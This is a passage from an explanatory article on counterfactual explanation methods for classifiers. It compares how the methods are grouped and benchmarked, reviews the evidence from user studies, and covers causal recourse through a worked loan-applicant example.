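| Features changed, DiCE | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.71 | 1.88 |

The ensemble always found a valid, actionable answer. Stępka and colleagues write that no other approach did, but in their results DiCE did too. Picking at random from the same nine methods did worse on the quality measures, so the selection step helps, not just the variety of methods. But the ensemble's good average rank is partly due to the choice of measures. The procedure directly optimises three of the seven, and its filters and large pool of candidates ensure good results on two more, coverage and actionability. Only sparsity and instability are independent tests, and the ensemble did clearly worse than DiCE on sparsity on all four datasets.

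It is also unclear how much each method contributes, because the published shares of final answers from each method should total 100% per dataset but total 131% on Adult. On FICO, where they total 99%, DiCE supplied 33% of the final answers, CADEX 28% and Wachter and colleagues' method 14%. A bank might therefore get most of the benefit from three or four methods, without running and maintaining nine.

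### Do the explanations help people?

People did not use the explanations in any of these benchmarks. Stępka and colleagues model users' preferences with a mathematical utility function instead of real users. The researchers select a single explanation because research on *choice overload* suggests that people choose better from a few options than from many.

In 2021, Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, covering 100 methods. Only 36 of the papers included a user study, 25 tested their own method on people, and seven compared methods with each other. Seven papers are far too few to show whether people do better with a counterfactual from one family than from another.

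The studies reviewed had moderately encouraging results for counterfactuals in general. Lim and colleagues (2009) found that people performed better with several kinds of explanation, including "what if" and "why not", than with none. Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared four styles of explanation for biased and unbiased classifiers, and counterfactuals had the largest effect. Other studies found that counterfactuals took more mental effort and didn't always beat the alternatives.

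User studies also cast doubt on some of the benchmarks' measures. Counterfactuals that change a single feature score best on sparsity, but people in experiments by Förster and colleagues (2020) preferred two or three changes. If that holds for loans, our applicant might prefer earning 32 with a debt of 6 to cutting her debt to 5, although the second option scores better on both sparsity and proximity. Keane and colleagues knew of no study establishing which mathematical distance matches people's sense of a small change.

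They propose that benchmarks report *relative distance*, a method's average distance divided by the average distance to the nearest real counterfactual. For our applicant, a debt of 5 would score 1.00/1.70, or about 0.59. This would make studies with different datasets easier to compare, but we would still need to test the assumption that people find explanations with lower scores more helpful.

People can also be satisfied with a misleading explanation. Keane and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who found that people may trust a model more when its explanations leave out sensitive features such as race and gender. That experiment didn't use counterfactuals, but a lender could create the same impression by choosing counterfactuals that omit those features.

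Five years after that review, Stefanowski considers human evaluation still neglected across explainable AI. He cites a survey of 381 papers in the field, of which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in depth. He also describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a neural network recognised animals in photographs. The explanations highlighted parts of each image, so the survey doesn't test counterfactuals, but it shows that people's preferences can depend on their experience. Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred one called ProtoPNet, while those new to such methods preferred another, ACE.

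Stefanowski concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires aren't enough, and recommends pilot studies and extra questions that check people's answers. For counterfactuals, a more direct test would be to give refused loan applicants advice from different methods, then compare how well they predict the model's decisions, which changes they attempt, and how many eventually get the loan.

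## Methods that cross the four families, and other ways of grouping them

CADEX did best in Mazzine and Martens' benchmark, but it is hard to say which family its result should count towards. It uses Adam or a similar algorithm to follow a neural network's gradient until the decision changes. That closely matches Guidotti's definition of an optimisation method, yet he lists CADEX under heuristic search, perhaps because it limits which features may change and in which direction. Moving CADEX from one family to the other would change any comparison of their averages.

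### Awkward members

Several other methods fit their families just as loosely:

| Method | Guidotti's family | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | optimisation | it works only on tree ensembles and routes each candidate through their branches |
| Feature tweaking | decision tree | it reads the black box's own trees and trains no surrogate |
| LORE | decision tree | a genetic algorithm produces the data for its tree |
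| NICE | instance-based | it picks one real example, then searches greedily between that example and the applicant |
| MOC | heuristic search | it minimises four objectives with an adapted standard algorithm, NSGA-II |

MOC is the hardest method to classify under these definitions. Like an optimisation method, it uses an existing algorithm to minimise a loss, but it minimises four losses instead of one. If instance-based and tree methods also count as heuristic search, as Guidotti grants they could, only the optimisation and heuristic-search families remain, and the boundary between them is unclear.

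Some decision-tree methods search the black box's own trees, while others search a surrogate that imitates it, and this difference matters more to users than the family label. Guidotti separates Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's exact method, which uses the black box's own trees, from TBCE, which uses a surrogate. But he groups feature tweaking with TBCE and LORE, although it also uses the real model.

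### Training a generator once

Most of the methods described so far start a new search for each applicant. Verma and colleagues describe an alternative called *amortised inference*, in which a model learns in advance to produce counterfactuals and then answers each new request quickly. Karimi and colleagues, who put such methods in a separate category, agree that they are fast but warn that they find counterfactuals for fewer people and work poorly on tables that mix numbers and categories.

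FRACE, a 2020 method for images, trains a *generative adversarial network*. One network alters images while another is trained to distinguish altered images from real ones, which pushes the first towards realistic changes. Guidotti classifies FRACE as an optimisation method. Its training minimises a loss, but once trained, it needn't minimise one for each new image.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that lead to rewards. In *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026), each action raises or lowers one feature by a small step. The program receives 10 points for changing the decision, minus penalties for the number of changed features and the distance. If debts range from 0 to 50 and a step is 1% of the range, cutting our applicant's debt from 10 to 5 takes ten actions.

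Their new idea is to give the program the black box's current decision at every step. Across seven datasets, this raised the share of valid answers from 88–99% to 95–100%. DiCE and an earlier reinforcement-learning method, ReLAX, always gave valid answers in the same tests, so the change mainly closes a gap with existing methods. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee quick answers either. For example, SAC-FACT, a 2023 method, trains a separate model for every input it explains.

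### CounterFlowNet

Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, use a *generative flow network*. Such a network builds an object step by step, and training makes its chance of producing each object proportional to a reward. CounterFlowNet builds a counterfactual as follows:

1. Choose a feature to change, or stop.
2. Choose a new value for that feature. For numerical features, the choice is among 64 intervals in the main tests on mixed data.
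3. Return to step 1, without changing the same feature twice.

The reward multiplies four factors, for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, each raised to a power that sets its weight. With the weights from most of the mixed-data tests, and leaving out the last two factors, the reward for a loan applicant is

R = (1 − (P(refuse) − P(grant)) − 0.1) × e^(−0.4d)

Here d is the distance, for which we can use the scaled cost. The method keeps the bracket between 0 and 1.

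| Income, debt | Decision | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 10 (unchanged) | refused | 0.44 |
| 30, 7 | refused | 0.55 |
| 30, 4 | granted | 0.62 |
| 42, 10 | granted | 0.55 |

The candidate with a debt of 7 is refused, yet its reward is slightly higher than that of the approved candidate with an income of 42 (0.553 against 0.549). Refused candidates deliberately get partial rewards, because if they all got zero, the rewards wouldn't indicate which were close to approval. But a network that sampled exactly in proportion to these rewards would often produce refused candidates, so CounterFlowNet filters them out afterwards.

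The experiments also use a "reward temperature" of 40. If this is an exponent on the reward, as is common in flow networks, a debt of 4 would come up about 90 times as often as the refused debt of 7 and about 120 times as often as the income of 42. So a sharper reward produces fewer refusals, but it also rarely produces the approved alternative that would have given the applicant a choice.

The table shows results for a neural network trained on the Adult data. Its first row counts changes of more than 5% of a feature's range. DiCoFlex is another one-pass generator, based on a normalising flow.

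| | CounterFlowNet | DiCE | C-CHVAE | DiCoFlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features changed | 36% | 50% | 98% | 97% |
| Categorical features changed | 27% | 5% | 6% | 49% |
| Diversity | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

CounterFlowNet made the smallest numerical changes on all five datasets in this test, and between 94% and 100% of its answers were valid. DiCE's answers looked more typical of the data on all five, judged by the local outlier factor, which is unsurprising because this version of DiCE uses a k-d tree to look up real examples.

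By Guidotti's definitions, that version is instance-based. Furman and colleagues ran random and genetic versions of DiCE in their other tests. Saleem and colleagues call DiCE a gradient-based approach but report results only for its random search. "DiCE" can therefore refer to methods from three of the four families, and a benchmark result for it means little unless we know which version was used.

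Training CounterFlowNet took up to ten hours per dataset on one graphics card. In ten hours, a solver that needs five seconds per explanation could produce explanations for 7,200 applicants. CounterFlowNet therefore suits a bank with many applicants and a stable model, since its generator learns from one black box and would need retraining after a major update.

New rules for individual features take less work to add, because the user can remove forbidden changes from the network's options without retraining it. One test on the Adult dataset fixed sex, race, native country and marital status, and allowed age and education only to increase. When these rules were added after training, 97% of the answers were valid, compared with 99% when the network had trained with them.

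### Language models and diffusion models

Some counterfactual generators for text build on a pretrained language model, which already writes fluent sentences. Polyjuice, from 2021, fine-tunes GPT-2 to fill in blanks. The user marks where a sentence should change and gives a code for the kind of change, such as negation or deletion. PCIG, from 2020, finds the words that most affect the classifier's prediction and replaces them with words that a language model scores as a good fit and a dictionary lists as having the opposite emotion. Guidotti files Polyjuice under optimisation but PCIG under heuristic search.

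Current chat models can write such variations from a plain instruction, with no fine-tuning. But the chat model is separate from the black-box classifier being explained, and it may rewrite a review so that any reader would call it positive while the classifier still labels it negative. Sending each draft to the classifier and asking for another attempt if the label hasn't changed solves this problem, but it brings back a separate search for every input.

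*Diffusion models* learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. To generate a counterfactual, a method can add some noise to the original photograph and then use the classifier's gradient to steer the noise removal towards the desired class. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the photograph. Like the optimisation family, this approach follows a gradient for each new image, but it relies on a generator trained in advance to make the result realistic.

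### Sorting by other questions

Other researchers divide the field differently. Saleem and colleagues report that NICE's developers also use four groups: nearest unlike neighbours, generative methods, genetic algorithms and satisfiability problems. Duong and colleagues' groups are gradient-based methods, autoencoders, heuristic search and integer linear optimisation. They put FACE under heuristic search and mention CEGP under both gradient-based methods and heuristic search.

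All these schemes still group methods mainly by technique, but other differences between methods matter more to the people who use them. The table compares feature tweaking, FACE and MINT on six questions about these differences. MINT, from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), uses a causal model to recommend actions.

| Question | Feature tweaking | FACE | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|
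| How does it search? | decision tree | instance-based | optimisation |
| What must it see? | model structure | model outputs and reference data | model structure and a causal model |
| Which quality does it add to validity? | low cost | realism | causal consistency |
| Does it give a profile or actions? | profile | profile | actions |
| Do its values come from the data? | debatable | yes | not necessarily |
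| How many people does one answer cover? | one | one | one |

Verma and colleagues base their review on the second and third questions, comparing 39 papers by the assumptions and desired properties of their methods. They intend it to help developers choose an algorithm. An outside auditor who can only submit queries could also use it to rule out feature tweaking and MINT, which they couldn't do from the family names alone.

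Karimi and colleagues distinguish between profiles and actions, which helps a bank work out what it can honestly promise. A profile explains the refusal, but the bank needs more evidence to claim that certain steps will lead to approval. Their survey covers more than 50 technical papers, the vast majority of which produce only profiles.

Knowing where a method's values come from helps to predict odd values and privacy leaks, but the source isn't always clear. Guidotti calls feature tweaking endogenous because the trees' thresholds cover the whole range of each feature. But a threshold needn't match anyone's record. In the small loan forest, feature tweaking recommended a debt of 1, which no reference customer had.

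These three methods share the same answer to the last question, but AReS differs because it gives one set of rules for a whole population. A regulator looking for discrimination may learn more from such rules than from thousands of individual explanations. Guidotti puts AReS in the optimisation family, alongside methods that advise one applicant.

### Why classifications disagree

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined 11 papers that classify explanation methods of all kinds. Some of the papers group methods by how they work, and others by what they produce. Others classify methods along several separate dimensions, such as whether a method explains one decision or the whole model. The rest mix these approaches.

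One paper classes counterfactuals as local explanations and another as example-based explanations. Both are right, because a counterfactual is an example that explains one decision. Some disagreements are harder to justify. Two of the papers separate methods that perturb the input from methods that use the model's gradients or structure. They put DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on opposite sides, although both score how much each feature contributed to an output.

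Speith's main complaint is that authors often present categories as mutually exclusive when a method can belong to several. This explains most of the awkward cases above. "Optimisation" and "heuristic search" describe how a method works, "instance-based" describes where its counterfactuals come from, and "decision tree" names a tool it uses. NICE can therefore be both instance-based and heuristic.

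Speith recommends recording each dimension separately and allowing several entries in one dimension. NICE would then be recorded as a greedy search from a real example that needs only query access, uses values from the data and explains one decision. This is more informative than a single label, but a scheme with too many dimensions no longer gives a newcomer an overview. Speith cites an earlier proposal with more than 30 dimensions as an example.

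### When changing one feature changes another

One of CounterFlowNet's published examples is an unmarried 25-year-old salesman with a low predicted income. The counterfactual changes his relationship to "wife" but leaves his sex as "male". It also gives him a professional degree without making him older.

Most methods in all four families can make this kind of mistake because they assume that one feature can change while the others stay the same. Realism terms and real examples make strange combinations of values less likely, but they capture only which values occur together, not which cause the others.

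Karimi and colleagues express the usual assumption as x′ = x + δ, where δ lists the changes and everything else stays fixed. In the causal version, the person takes an action, and x′ is the record that results after its effects on other features. A *structural causal model* provides the equations for those effects. The method then minimises the cost of the action instead of the distance from x to x′.

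Suppose that earning more lets the bank's customers pay off debt, according to this equation:

debt = 22 − 0.5 × income + u

The term u stands for everything else that affects a person's debt. The effect of a pay rise then follows in three steps:

1. *Abduction* infers u from the applicant's record. An income of 30 predicts a debt of 7, and she owes 10, so u is 3.
2. *Action* sets her income to a new value, such as 35.
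3. *Prediction* recalculates her debt as 22 − 17.5 + 3 = 7.5.

With an income of 35 and a debt of 7.5, her score is exactly 0 and the bank approves. She has to act only on her income, a scaled change of 0.625, whereas paying her debt down to 5 directly is a scaled change of 1.0. Yet her final record is 1.125 away from where she started, further than the closest counterfactual. The smallest action therefore does not lead to the closest profile, and Karimi and colleagues argue that the smallest action should take priority.

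The effect can also work against her. If each extra thousand of income brings 250 of new debt, perhaps because the better job is in a more expensive city, an income of 40 comes with a debt of 12.5. Her score is then −0.5 and the bank refuses her again. She would need an income of 50.

A causal model also allows for features that can change but that a person can't change directly. A credit score, for example, rises when someone repays debts regularly. A method that treats features as independent has to either hold the credit score fixed or recommend raising it as if the person could do so directly.

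The right equations are hard to find. Karimi and colleagues stress that observational data alone can't determine them, and that exact answers require the true model. Later methods search for actions that succeed with high probability, but they still require knowledge of which features affect which.

Duong and colleagues' method, ProCE, estimates the equations from data using LiNGAM, which infers causal directions from noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. ProCE adds a penalty based on these equations to a genetic search that also uses prototypes, so it combines techniques from several families. The penalty compares a feature with the value its causes predict. This is a reasonable check on a profile, but it could penalise our applicant for paying off her debt directly, because a debt of 5 is below the 7 her income predicts.

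A modest error in the equations can make the advice wrong. If each extra thousand of income actually reduces debt by 250 instead of 500, an income of 35 gives the applicant a debt of 8.75 and a score of −0.25. Wachter and colleagues are understandably reluctant to rely on causal models, but holding every other feature constant is also a causal assumption. It assumes that changing one feature has no effect on the others, which is probably wrong for income and debt.
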